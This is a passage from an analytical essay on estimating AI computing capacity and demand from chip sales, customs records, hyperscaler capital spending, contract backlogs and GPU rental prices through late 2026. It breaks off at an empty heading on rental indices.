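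There is little direct evidence on the lag. CoreWeave reported that installation took about three months in May 2025 and happened "within weeks" by the end of the year. But CoreWeave is a specialist cloud company and may install chips faster than its competitors, and its figures exclude the time chips spend with server makers. Epoch AI's range for the industry is 0.5 to 2 quarters. The lag also changes with the technology. In early 2025, overheating racks reportedly delayed many GB200 installations for months after delivery.

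Using one typical lag for every chip can itself cause a large error. Suppose two-thirds of chips wait a year and the rest enter service immediately. If cumulative sales grew from 6.7 million to 20 million H100e over the past year, 11.1 million H100e are now in service, which is two-thirds of the old total plus one-third of the new one. An analyst who applied the one-year lag to every chip would estimate 6.7 million.

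### Chips waiting for power

In a podcast interview in late 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company was short of power and finished buildings, not chips, and could have chips in inventory that it couldn't plug in. Sales figures include such chips even though they are not yet installed, let alone in use. These idle chips are poor evidence of weak demand, since Microsoft may have customers waiting for them.

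Nadella did not say how many chips were waiting to be installed. Cost limits how long a company can leave chips idle. CoreWeave added 260 MW in the last quarter of 2025, enough for almost 120,000 new chips. At $30,000–40,000 each, buying them a quarter early would have tied up roughly $4 billion in equipment that earned nothing. Epoch AI therefore argues that a lasting power shortage would eventually reduce chip sales, and that healthy sales suggest there was no severe shortage recently. The argument is reasonable over a year or two but weaker over a few quarters, because companies can buy chips they cannot yet install to secure their place in line.

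### Totals in late 2026

Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the amount of compute sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. In 2023 it grew by a factor of roughly six, according to Epoch AI. Companies sold about 4 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025. If quarterly sales kept growing at 2.5 times a year, the total sold would have reached about 39 million H100e by the end of September 2026. About 31 million of that would have been in service if chips entered service one quarter after they were sold, and about 25 million if they took two quarters.

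Li estimated in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that compute capacity grew 2.6× in a year. Multiplying the 16 million H100e sold by September 2025 by 2.6 gives 42 million, close to the 39 million. Both figures use Epoch AI's sales data, so their agreement shows only that the arithmetic is consistent.

Chip counts can understate growth in compute. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs, 65% more than in the previous quarter, but their combined compute doubled to 2 million H100e (You, *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*). Chip counts are also easy to confuse with H100e. The New York Times reported in July 2026, in a passage reprinted by the newsletter *Weekly*, that data centres held about 20 million AI chips. This number matches the figure of 20 million H100e for the end of 2025 only by coincidence.

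### What customs records add

Company accounts are a poor guide to where chips end up. About 20% of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2026 came from customers with headquarters in Taiwan, many of them server makers. Nvidia estimated that 76% of the data-centre part of this revenue ultimately came from customers in the United States and Europe. Trade records can help locate the hardware. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that 72% of global AI compute since 2022 had gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

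Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips and many AI servers, publishes its exports within about ten days of the end of each month. The US Census Bureau publishes imports by country and product several weeks later. Both use the international Harmonized System, whose first six digits mean the same everywhere. No six-digit code covers AI hardware alone:

| Code | Official category | AI hardware it can include | What else it includes |
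|---|---|---|---|
| 8471.50 | Computer processing units | AI servers | Ordinary servers, some desktop computers |
| 8471.80 | Other computer units | Some accelerator cards | Other add-on equipment |
| 8473.30 | Computer parts | Boards carrying AI chips | Motherboards, memory modules |
| 8542.31 | Processors and controllers | AI chips on their own | Processors for phones, cars and appliances |

Taiwanese companies build many AI servers in Mexico, so a chip may appear in Taiwan's exports to Mexico and again in American imports from Mexico, and adding the two flows would count it twice. Following a single customs code can also mislead when assembly moves. In 2025 Nvidia announced plans for Foxconn and Wistron to assemble its systems in Texas. As that work grows, the United States will import more boards and fewer finished servers, and imports under code 8471.50 would fall for reasons unrelated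 to demand.

Neither the number of units nor their value tracks compute well. Suppose a company imports 100 servers with eight H100s each, at $270,000 a server. The next year it imports ten NVL72 racks, each holding 72 Blackwell chips, at $3.35 million a rack.

| | First year | Second year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 100 | 10 | −90% |
| Value | $27 million | $33.5 million | +24% |
| Compute | 800 H100e | 1,820 H100e | +128% |

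Prices can also rise without any change in the hardware, for instance when memory becomes scarce. Import values then grow faster than the number of chips.

Tariffs change when companies import servers. If a company needs 100 servers a month but expects a tariff in two months, it might import 150 in each of those months and 50 in each of the next two. Imports would jump by 50% and then fall by two-thirds, even though the company installed 100 servers a month throughout. American importers rushed in many kinds of goods in early 2025, before the new tariffs of that April. The government then exempted servers and chips from those tariffs, so some buyers had rushed unnecessarily. Averaging imports over six months or more removes most of this distortion, but also hides real turning points.

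Smuggling mainly affects estimates for individual countries. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 300,000 to 1.6 million H100e of Nvidia chips into mainland China in 2024 and 2025. Its central estimate of official Nvidia sales there since 2022 is 400,000 H100e. Chinese buyers could hold up to five times as much Nvidia compute as official sales suggest. Smuggling hardly changes the world total, because Nvidia had already recorded the sales, usually to server makers or smaller cloud companies elsewhere in Asia.

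### Can freight indices detect AI hardware?

Rail freight was useful in the Li Keqiang index because heavy industry moves large amounts of coal, ore and steel. AI hardware is extremely light for its value. Huang gave the weight of an NVL72 rack as 3,000 pounds, or 1.36 tonnes, and SemiAnalysis put its price at $3.2–3.5 million. At the middle of that range:

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
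| Racks | $100 billion ÷ $3.35 million | 29,850 |
| Compute | 29,850 × 72 chips × 2.53 H100e | 5.4 million H100e |
| Weight | 29,850 × 1.36 tonnes | 40,600 tonnes |

These racks would hold more than a quarter of all the compute sold by the end of 2025, and three or four long coal trains could carry them. Other reported prices range from $2.6 million to $4 million a rack. The racks would weigh 52,000 tonnes in total at the lowest of these prices and 34,000 tonnes at the highest.

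The American freight system moves about 20 billion US tons a year (18 billion tonnes), according to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics. The racks would add 0.0002%. Raising total tonnage by 0.1% would take some $45 trillion of racks. General freight indices therefore cannot be used to track AI hardware. Even the concrete and steel for data centres are a small share of US freight.

Air cargo figures are somewhat more useful, because companies often fly goods this valuable. The racks would still be less than 0.1% of the more than 60 million tonnes that the world's airlines carry each year. If every rack left from Taoyuan, Taiwan's main cargo airport, they would make up about 2% of the roughly 2 million tonnes it handles each year. That could show up in the data, but a new phone or a change in online shopping could also affect the figures.

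Customs records that combine value and weight are more useful. The United States publishes both for air imports under each code. An NVL72 is worth about $2,500 a kilogram, while an ordinary server that costs $10,000 and weighs 25 kilograms is worth $400 a kilogram. If the value per kilogram of imported servers rises sharply, AI machines probably make up more of the total, although rising prices also increase the value per kilogram.

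Transformers and generators are heavy and have their own customs codes, so their shipments are easier to track, but they indicate power capacity rather than chips. The racks in the example need about 4.5 GW of IT power, or 5.4 GW total at a PUE of 1.2. Full backup would take 1,800 diesel generators of 3 MW each. An increase of that size would be visible in generator imports, though domestic factories make many of the generators. Transformers are a weaker guide because utilities also buy them to replace old equipment and connect power plants. Transformers and generators often arrive before the chips, so their shipments are more useful for forecasting capacity in service than for measuring it.

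### Double ordering and stockpiling

Chip orders can swing much more than chip installations. When chips are scarce, suppliers ration them, so buyers order more than they need. A company that wants 100 chips and expects to receive half of what it orders will order 200. Once supply catches up, its orders fall to 100, although its needs have not changed. It may also place the same order with two server makers and cancel one later, much as data-centre developers apply to several utilities for one connection.

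Stockpiling has a similar effect even when nobody duplicates an order. Suppose a cloud company and its server maker each keep a stock equal to one quarter's deliveries:

| Quarter | Chips the cloud company installs | Chips it orders | Chips the server maker orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 120 | 140 | 180 |
| 3 | 120 | 120 | 100 |
| 4 | 120 | 120 | 120 |

In the second quarter the cloud company orders 120 chips to install and 20 to enlarge its stock. The server maker has to deliver 140, so it orders 180 from the chip maker, including 40 for its own stock. A 20% rise in installations therefore leads to an 80% rise in orders to the chip maker. In the next quarter those orders drop by 44%, although installations have not fallen. An analyst who saw only the chip maker's orders would conclude that demand had collapsed.

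Recorded revenue is a safer measure of demand than orders, because duplicate orders that buyers cancel before delivery never become sales. Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta had each ordered at least $10 billion of Blackwell racks by January 2025, according to The Information, but they cancelled or delayed some of those orders when the racks overheated. Revenue still includes chips that buyers stockpile, which an analyst can detect by comparing a company's purchases with the power it brings into service. CoreWeave added 490 MW in 2025, enough for about 247,000 chips. If it had bought 400,000 that year, about 150,000 would have been in storage or on their way to a data centre.

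## What does capital spending reveal about expected demand?

Capital spending (capex) is the money companies put into buildings, servers and other long-lived assets. Chip sales record what companies have already bought, while capex also reflects how much compute they expect to sell or use. A data centre started in 2026 may not open until 2028, so managers have to guess what customers will want by then. Large listed companies report their capex every quarter and usually forecast it for the rest of the year.

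### Why spending follows growth in demand

Economists call the link between demand and investment the accelerator. John Maurice Clark described it in 1917, using the example of railways, whose orders for new cars depended on how fast traffic was growing. In its simplest form,

Investment = (planned increase in capacity + replacement) × price

Suppose a company starts with 10 GW of IT power. New capacity costs $38 billion per gigawatt. Replacing old equipment costs less, at $26 billion per gigawatt, because the company keeps the building.

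| Year | Capacity wanted by the end of the year | Increase | Replacement | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 GW | 2 GW | 1 GW | $102 billion |
| 2 | 14 GW | 2 GW | 1 GW | $102 billion |
| 3 | 17 GW | 3 GW | 1 GW | $140 billion |
| 4 | 18 GW | 1 GW | 1 GW | $64 billion |

In the second year, capacity grows by 17% while spending stays flat. In the fourth year, spending falls by 54%, although customers want more capacity than ever. An analyst who used spending to measure the level of demand would conclude that demand had collapsed.

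Companies do not report how much of their capex goes on replacement, but depreciation, the quarterly write-down of their assets, is a rough guide. Alphabet, Google's parent company, recorded $8.4 billion of depreciation and $51.4 billion of capex in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026). If replacement equalled depreciation, 84% of the spending would be for growth. The true share may be higher, because Alphabet writes servers off over six years and the ones it retires today were bought when it owned far fewer. The share would be lower if AI chips became obsolete much sooner than six years.

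The formula also assumes that companies can buy everything they plan to. In October 2026, Microsoft cut its capex forecast for the year from $175 billion to $170 billion because outside suppliers were delivering capacity late, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). On the call announcing the cut, its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said "We still have demand that exceeds supply" (*Microsoft's cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*, Herrera, 2026). When suppliers cannot keep up, capex understates the growth managers expect.

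### What $100 billion buys

Epoch AI puts the capital cost of an AI data centre at $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power. Servers and networking account for $26 billion of this, and land, buildings and utility works for $12 billion. At that price $100 billion buys 2.6 GW, but the answer changes a good deal with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Capacity from $100 billion |
|---|---|
| All of it pays for complete AI data centres | 2.6 GW |
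| Three-quarters of it is for AI | 2.0 GW |
| Equipment costs 20% more | 2.3 GW |
| The company leases its buildings and buys only equipment | 3.8 GW |
| The company has paid only for buildings so far | 8.3 GW of empty halls |

S&P Global's *Hyperscaler earnings quarterly* (2026) gives a lower cost of $25–30 billion per gigawatt. Much of the gap probably comes from the two estimates using different units, since Epoch AI's figure is about $30 billion when measured per gigawatt of total facility power. The S&P Global estimate also leaves out custom chips such as Google's TPUs.

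Only part of Amazon's capital spending goes to AI, because the company also spends on warehouses and delivery equipment. Its cloud unit, AWS, accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion it spent in the third quarter. That is 65%, although Fitzgerald puts the share at 73%. The AWS spending also includes ordinary cloud servers.

Leases can push the estimate either way. Accountants treat a finance lease much like a purchase, so some companies include its full value in capex when the lease begins. An operating lease, which is closer to ordinary rent, adds nothing to capex. Microsoft's total capex for the quarter was $45.2 billion, but it paid only $39.4 billion in cash, according to 凤凰网's *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026). Finance leases and the timing of payments explain such gaps.

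About three-quarters of Microsoft's capex went on short-lived assets, mainly processors, and Hood said this included higher costs for memory and storage, as 陆 (2026) reported in *微软最新财报出炉*. A year earlier, when Microsoft spent $34.9 billion, the short-lived share was roughly half, according to Directions on Microsoft (2025). Total capex grew by 30%, but spending on short-lived assets nearly doubled and spending on long-lived assets fell by about a third. Higher memory prices explain some of the increase in short-lived spending, and large finance leases had raised the earlier figure for long-lived assets. Applying Epoch AI's fixed split to both quarters would have missed the change.

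Companies also pay for things at different times from when they use them. A company building a 1 GW site might spend $12 billion on construction in one year and $26 billion on equipment in the next. Dividing each year's spending by $38 billion gives 0.3 GW and then 0.7 GW, although the site has no capacity in service until it is finished. Deposits on chips can move spending even further ahead of capacity. Some hardware never enters its maker's capex. Alphabet put $11 billion of cash into inventory in the first nine months of 2026, and Rijo notes that Alphabet had begun selling complete TPU systems. Those systems will count towards the buyers' capex.

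Microsoft and Amazon each reported adding at least a gigawatt of capacity in the last quarter of 2025, which allows a rough check on estimates of capacity from capital spending. Microsoft's capex that quarter was $37.5 billion, enough to buy about 1 GW at $38 billion per gigawatt. The close match is partly luck, because Microsoft had paid for much of the added capacity earlier, and some of that capacity was not for AI.

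Converting dollars into gigawatts is more reliable than converting them into H100 equivalents. Epoch AI uses the same cost per watt for every site because the price of AI chips per watt has hardly changed. Newer chips do more calculation per watt, so a constant budget buys more compute each year but about the same amount of power.

### Spending and forecasts in October 2026

The four largest spenders reported these figures for the third quarter of 2026:

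| Company | Capex, third quarter | Change from a year earlier | Forecast for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | +118% | About $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | +114% | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | +30% | About $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | +80% | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $210 billion | +84% | $720–740 billion |

The totals are approximate because the companies use different definitions. Amazon's forecast, for instance, covers only cash spending, while its quarterly figure here includes finance leases. If three-quarters of the $210 billion was for AI, that share would pay for about 4 GW of IT power.

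None of the four gave a dollar figure for 2027. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" than in 2026, and Alphabet expects its capex to "increase significantly". Fitzgerald thinks a combined total of $1 trillion is likely. By the accelerator formula, if prices stay constant, an increase from $730 billion to $1 trillion would mean the companies plan to add much more capacity in 2027 than in 2026. If they expected demand to grow by the same number of gigawatts in both years, they would have little reason to raise spending.

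Outside analysts' forecasts are less useful because they mostly follow what managers announce. Analysts had expected Alphabet to spend $115–120 billion in 2026, but the company's first forecast was $175–185 billion, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Alphabet's 2026 capex forecast soars* (2026). Between August 2025 and February 2026, analysts raised their 2027 forecasts for the 14 largest listed data centre operators by 56% (Arnold, *AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed*, 2026). Someone who used analysts' forecasts as a proxy in 2025 would have underestimated even what companies were already planning.

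### Contracts and debts outside capex

A contract backlog is the value of the goods and services that customers have signed contracts for but the company has not yet delivered. Company accounts list it as remaining performance obligations. Alphabet's backlog, which consists mainly of Google Cloud contracts, was $567.7 billion at the end of September 2026, according to its *FAQs and General Information*. Microsoft's was $677 billion, up 73% in a year, according to its *FY27 Q1*.

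Backlogs combine how much customers want with how far ahead they sign. A contract for $10 billion of compute next year and one for $1 billion a year over ten years add the same amount to a backlog. Anthropic, for example, has promised to pay Microsoft at least $44.9 billion between November 2026 and May 2033, which averages $6.8 billion a year. Herrera reports that Anthropic owes this money regardless of how much compute it uses, so the contract, like the provider's revenue, measures reserved capacity.

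A backlog can also understate demand because it leaves out pay-as-you-go customers, and customers who have signed contracts may use more than they committed to. In July 2026 Alphabet said that existing cloud customers were exceeding their commitments by more than 50%, according to a transcript from AllMind AI. A backlog can also grow because a company is short of capacity, since work it cannot deliver remains in the backlog.

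New orders are more up to date but very uneven. Microsoft signed commercial contracts worth 12% less in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. 凤凰网 attributed the fall to a very large Azure order in the year-earlier quarter, when new contracts had risen by 112%. Together, the two changes left orders 87% above their level two years earlier.

Companies also make large promises to their own suppliers. In *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (2026), Rijo found three such items in Alphabet's quarterly filing:

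| Promise | Amount |
|---|---|
| Purchases of chips, servers, electricity, video rights and other items | $924.4 billion |
| Data centre and energy leases that have not yet started | $130.5 billion |
| Guarantees for other companies' data centres and power equipment | $98.5 billion |

Alphabet's purchase commitments equal 18 quarters of capex at the latest rate. They are good evidence that the company expects to keep growing, but much of the amount will become capex when the goods arrive, so adding the two together would count the same servers twice. Leases that have not begun are the easiest item to miss, because they do not appear on the balance sheet until the tenant can use the building.

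Meta keeps some construction out of its capex by using separate companies. It owns 20% of data centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion. Outside investors own the rest, and their share of the cost is $32.8 billion, almost as much as Meta's entire capex for the third quarter. The separate companies typically borrow to build the sites and repay their lenders out of Meta's rent. Meta will start leasing the Texas site in 2028 and the Louisiana site in 2029. Its commitment may be shorter than the life of the buildings. When Meta announced the Louisiana venture in 2025, its lease had an initial term of four years with options to extend, and it guaranteed part of the site's value in case it left.

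Borrowing is a poorer guide to expected demand than these contracts. Alphabet issued $28.7 billion of notes and sold $12.4 billion of shares in the third quarter, after its capex exceeded the cash from its business by $9.1 billion. But that shortfall also reflected a $5.2 billion European fine and a growing inventory of TPU systems. A company with plenty of cash can build just as much without borrowing. Over the year to September, the four companies together had $62.4 billion of cash from their businesses left after capex, 70% less than a year earlier, so they will probably borrow to fund more of their future growth.

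### How one promise appears several times

AI companies rent from one another, so a single customer's promise can enter several sets of accounts. Suppose an AI developer promises a hyperscaler $30 billion over five years. The hyperscaler rents some of the capacity from a neocloud, a smaller cloud company that specialises in AI, and the neocloud buys chips:

| Company | What it reports | Amount |
|---|---|---|
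| Developer | Spending commitment | $30 billion |
| Hyperscaler | Contract backlog | $30 billion |
| Neocloud | Contract backlog | $20 billion |
| Chip maker | Orders | $10 billion |

The announcements add up to $90 billion, but the developer will pay only $30 billion. Chains like this are common. Arnold counted leases that hyperscalers signed with neoclouds in the six months to March 2026. Most run for five years, and together they may be worth more than $100 billion. To avoid double counting, an analyst has to measure at only one point in the chain, such as payments by the final customer or chips delivered.

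Suppliers that finance their customers make the figures harder still to interpret. If a chip maker invests $10 billion in a developer, and the developer spends it on the maker's chips, the maker records $10 billion of sales that its own money paid for. At a gross margin of 75%, roughly Nvidia's, it earns $7.5 billion on those sales, so its stake in the developer costs it a net $2.5 billion. An outside investor would risk the full $10 billion. The supplier's investment is therefore weaker evidence than an outside investor's that the investor expects the developer to succeed.

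Demand can be real even when a supplier finances it. The developer may have many paying users and may have chosen supplier financing because it was the cheapest way to raise money. A useful test is whether its users pay enough to cover the cost of the compute. Telecoms equipment makers lent heavily to their customers in the late 1990s, and many of those customers did not earn enough from their users to cover the cost of the equipment.

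A supplier can also own part of a customer whose contract is in its backlog. Google is a minority owner of Crux AI, whose contract makes up $16.8 billion of Alphabet's backlog, according to Rijo. That is only 3% of the backlog, so it hardly affects the total.

### The OpenAI contracts

OpenAI signed many of the largest contracts. In September 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI would buy $300 billion of computing from Oracle over about five years. In October OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's Azure cloud services. AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for a cent each as it installed AMD's chips and met other targets. Nvidia signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion as OpenAI deployed 10 GW of Nvidia systems. In November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put the company's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight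 years, an average of $175 billion a year. He expected annualised revenue to exceed $20 billion by the end of 2025.

Sceptics pointed out that OpenAI could pay these sums only if its revenue grew several times over or investors kept supplying money, and that some of the money came from its own suppliers. They also doubted that every announcement would become an order. In February 2026 Nvidia agreed to invest $30 billion in an ordinary funding round, far less than the $100 billion in the letter, which supports that doubt.

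Altman answered that OpenAI was more likely to have too little compute than too much. On Microsoft's October 2025 earnings call, an analyst asked instead whether customers with such concentrated contracts would be able to pay. Satya Nadella replied that Microsoft could use its data centres for many kinds of customer and for its own products, according to StatementDog's *微軟 (MSFT) 2026 Q1 法說會逐字稿*. Hood added that it could adjust equipment to the delivery dates in its contracts. CRN Asia's *Microsoft Q1 earnings* reported that the backlog covered many products and customers of all sizes, and that Nadella was content to have turned some business down. Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript* records that Nadella also stressed the backlog's average duration of only two years.

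The last of these reassurances weakened considerably almost immediately. *Microsoft Corporation Q1 FY2026 Earnings Call* notes that the $392 billion backlog Nadella and Hood described did not include OpenAI's new $250 billion order, which Microsoft and OpenAI had announced the day before. In January 2026 Microsoft disclosed that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of its backlog, which had reached $625 billion.

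The same $250 billion order accounts for most of the backlog's later growth. If all of it was still outstanding in September 2026, the rest of the backlog had grown from $392 billion to $427 billion, or by 9%, compared with 73% for the whole backlog. If Microsoft had already delivered $30 billion of the order, the rest had grown by 17%. Azure's revenue rose by 48% over the same year, so customers were using far more of Microsoft's services even though long-term commitments from customers other than OpenAI had grown slowly.

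Nadella's point about flexibility is the strongest part of Microsoft's case. If OpenAI failed because a rival took its users, Microsoft could probably rent the same chips to that rival. But if OpenAI failed because people wanted less AI than expected, other customers would be cutting back too. Flexibility protects Microsoft against picking the wrong developer, but it does not make OpenAI's contracts better evidence of what the public will buy.

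### Building ahead of demand

Managers may build even when they are far from sure that customers will come. Imagine that each gigawatt a company lacks costs it $60 billion in future profit, because customers move to a rival and stay there, while each gigawatt it does not need costs it $20 billion. If p is the probability that customers will need the next gigawatt, building it pays when

p × 60 > (1 − p) × 20

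The company keeps adding capacity until the chance that demand will exceed it falls to 25%. Its capital spending therefore reflects demand in an optimistic scenario, and an analyst who read it as the company's central forecast would overestimate the demand the company expects. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, made a similar argument in 2025, saying that wasting a couple of hundred billion dollars would be unfortunate but that moving too slowly was the greater risk.

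A company can also build before it knows whether it will need the capacity. It can secure the land, power and building for up to $12 billion per gigawatt, then decide later whether to spend another $26 billion per gigawatt on equipment. Since power connections take years to arrive, being able to expand quickly is valuable even if the company never does. Construction is therefore weaker evidence of expected demand than server purchases, especially as Alphabet expects its servers to last six years and its data centre assets seven to 40. In the third quarter, about 65% of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking, close to the 68% in Epoch AI's cost model, which suggests that Alphabet is not mainly holding empty buildings in reserve.

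Cheap finance lowers the demand that a project needs to break even. Cutting the interest rate from 8% to 5% saves $1.1 billion a year on a $38 billion data centre. Neoclouds often borrow against a hyperscaler's promise to rent from them, so their lenders may care more about the hyperscaler's credit than about demand for AI. Arnold warns that these rental contracts are much shorter than the life of the assets, which leaves the neoclouds exposed if demand is lower than expected.

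The main argument for treating capital spending as evidence of demand is that managers know things outsiders do not. They see how heavily customers use the chips, how fast that use is growing and which orders they have to turn away. In October 2025 Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, told analysts that Azure would have earned more with more capacity, although she could not say exactly how much. Managers also risk their companies' money, and in some cases their own. Mark Zuckerberg owns more than a tenth of Meta, although he also controls most of the votes, so other shareholders cannot block his spending.

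Azure's growth of 48% suggests that Microsoft found customers for the capacity it had invested in earlier. This evidence would be stronger if fewer of those customers were AI developers spending investors' money. It is also a better guide to demand over the next year than to demand in 2029. Managers can use current usage data to decide how many servers to order for nearly finished halls, but they have no usage data for a building that will open in three years. Server purchases are therefore probably based on knowledge of demand, while long leases and land purchases depend more on strategy.

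When four companies raise their spending together, their demand forecasts are not independent, because they watch one another's announcements, fear losing ground to one another and rent computing capacity to some of the same developers. If OpenAI or Anthropic overestimated its needs, several of them would overestimate demand at the same time.

### What share prices add

Share prices show that investors have often disliked this spending. Three of the four hyperscalers lost market value after the earnings calls of early 2026, which Arnold attributed to worries about their capital commitments. Kataria (2026) reported in *Alphabet postQ* that Alphabet's shares dipped in July when it raised its capex forecast, although its revenue had beaten expectations by 2.2%.

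Alphabet's shares fell by more than 10% in after-hours trading on October 28, according to *Alphabet stock drops after profit and sales fall* (Love and Alba, 2026). Microsoft's shares rose by about 4% that evening, according to *Microsoft's stock rises on solid earnings and revenue beat* (Wheatley, 2026). Microsoft had spent less than analysts expected and Azure had grown faster. But Alphabet had left its forecast for 2026 unchanged and reported weak advertising results, so its fall cannot be attributed to AI spending alone.

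A share price depends on expected profit, which may not rise and fall with demand for compute. If investors expect a company to sell twice as much compute at half the profit per unit, they have no reason to change what they pay for its shares. S&P Global described a similar split in March 2026, between two views that could both be right. Managers reported more demand than they could serve, while market analysts still could not connect the spending to appreciable returns.

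Investors also learn about usage mainly from the companies' own reports, so share prices are not an independent measure of it. They are more useful for judging managers' motives. If a company's shares fall each time it raises its capex forecast, its managers are less likely to be spending simply to please investors.

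## How can growing demand be told apart from growing supply?

Azure's revenue grew by 48% in a year in which Microsoft also opened a great deal of new capacity. More customers may have come, or Microsoft may at last have served customers it had been turning away. The difficulty is that

compute used ≤ the smaller of capacity in service and compute wanted

When sellers ration, capacity in service is a lower bound on demand at the current price, because customers want at least that much. When chips are going spare, it is an upper bound. Suppose capacity in service doubles from 100 to 200:

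| Case | Compute wanted | Compute used |
|---|---|---|
| Shortage throughout | 150, then 260 | 100, then 200 |
| Shortage that ends | 200, then 200 | 100, then 200 |
| Spare capacity throughout | 80, then 110 | 80, then 110 |

An analyst who tracked only capacity would see the same doubling in all three cases. Even an analyst who knew how much customers used could not tell the first case, where demand grew by 73%, from the second, where it did not grow. Economists call this the identification problem. Elmer Working described it in 1927, when others were drawing "demand curves" through market data that supply had also affected.

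### What prices add

Prices help tell the two apart because buyers normally buy less when a price rises. If customers use more compute and pay more per hour, demand must have grown. If they use more at a lower price, supply must have grown, but demand may have grown too. If they use less at a higher price, supply must have shrunk. If they use less at a lower price, demand must have fallen.

With one more number, an analyst can estimate how much demand grew:

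Growth in demand at a constant price = growth in compute used × (growth in price)^e

Each growth figure is a multiple, such as 2.6 for an increase of 160%. The exponent e is the elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1%. If compute used grew 2.6-fold, demand at a constant price grew by these multiples:

| Elasticity | Rents rise by 40% | Rents fall by 30% |
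|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 5.1 | 1.3 |

Demand grew in every cell of the table, so a fall in rents is not in itself evidence that customers are leaving.

The elasticity is hard to measure, for the reason Working gave. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* calls demand "relatively inelastic (for now)" and argues that if AI tools return five to ten times their cost, rents can rise a long way before users cut back. That is plausible for SemiAnalysis' own staff, whose experience the article describes, but less so for a company unsure what it gains from AI. A better estimate would need an event that changed supply but not demand. The overheating racks that delayed Nvidia's Blackwell chips in early 2025 might qualify.

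### Rents from 2023 to December 2026

In mid-2023, Amazon often listed a server with eight H100s at more than $60 an hour, or more than $7.50 a chip, according to IntuitionLabs. Rents then fell for two years. Amazon cut its H100 prices by about 44% in June 2025, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared*. Crosley (2025), in *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse*, put the total fall at 64% from a late-2024 peak of $8, but also cited an index from the data company Silicon Data that stood at only $3.06 in September 2024.

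| Date | Rent per H100 per hour | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | $3.06 | Silicon Data index |
| June 2025 | $2.36 | Silicon Data index |
| October 2025 | $1.70 | One-year contracts, SemiAnalysis survey |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | One-year contracts, SemiAnalysis survey |
| Mid-October 2026 | $2.74 | Index of neocloud transactions |

The three price measures differ, so only changes within the same measure are reliable. The price of one-year contracts rose by 38% in five months. In January 2026 Amazon raised the price of reserved time on a server with eight H200s by 15%, from $34.61 to $39.80 an hour. In May Epoch AI reported that the price of a GPU-hour had risen by roughly 30% since the start of the year, and said Anthropic and OpenAI were the most likely cause. Anthropic was reportedly doubling its compute spending, from about $3 billion in the first quarter to $6 billion in the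 second.

The world's AI capacity grew fast throughout. Falling H100 rents until mid-2025 therefore mean that supply was growing faster than demand at the going rent, and rising rents from late 2025 mean that demand was growing faster than supply. The evidence for the second period is stronger, because an H100 should become cheaper to rent as better chips arrive, even in a balanced market. Part of the earlier fall was therefore due to ageing. Most people in the industry had expected Blackwell to push H100 rents down further, but rents rose.

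Higher costs also contributed to the rise in rents. By January 2026 memory prices were heading for four to five times their level of a year earlier. Server makers raised their prices by more than their memory costs had risen, and SemiAnalysis found that some operators slowed or abandoned projects as a result. These changes would have raised rents even without new customers. But higher costs alone would also have reduced the amount of compute people used, and that amount almost certainly rose.

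Rents for AI chips rose steeply in early autumn 2026 and then fell part of the way back, which is why two reports published on November 30 seem to contradict one another. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described "a sudden overhang of supply", while Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reported that rents had gone up during the year. On the index from Ornn, a company that tracks completed rentals, the price of a Blackwell B200 rose from $6.38 an hour in early September to about $9.95 on November 8. By early December it had fallen to $8.92, which was 10% below the peak but still 40% above the price three months before.

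Rents for other chips fell further. By November 23, Ornn's H200 index was 16% below its November peak and its B300 index was 24% below its October peak, according to *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (SpaceX资讯, 2026). The article also describes a SemiAnalysis report that SpaceX had cut its rents for small Blackwell clusters from $15–15.50 to $10–12. After the cut, small customers paid about as much as Anthropic and Google, so most of the premium they had paid because chips were scarce was gone.

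Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, replied that the company's average chip rental price was rising. He wrote that groups of about 5,000 chips or fewer were getting cheaper, but some tightly connected clusters were getting more expensive (post reported in EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026)). Musk has a financial interest in the matter because SpaceX rents out chips, but the claim makes sense. A developer who needs 50,000 connected chips for one training run can't substitute ten separate groups of 5,000, so large clusters can be scarce while small ones sit unused.

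Part of the fall came from new restrictions that stopped providers from renting advanced chips to Chinese users, which removed customers without adding chips. The head of one neocloud estimated that this would free perhaps 1 GW for others, according to Internetua's *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch article. That is about 25% of what the four largest spenders' third-quarter AI budgets would buy. Ornn's head of markets called the effect a one-off dip.

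### How rental indices are built

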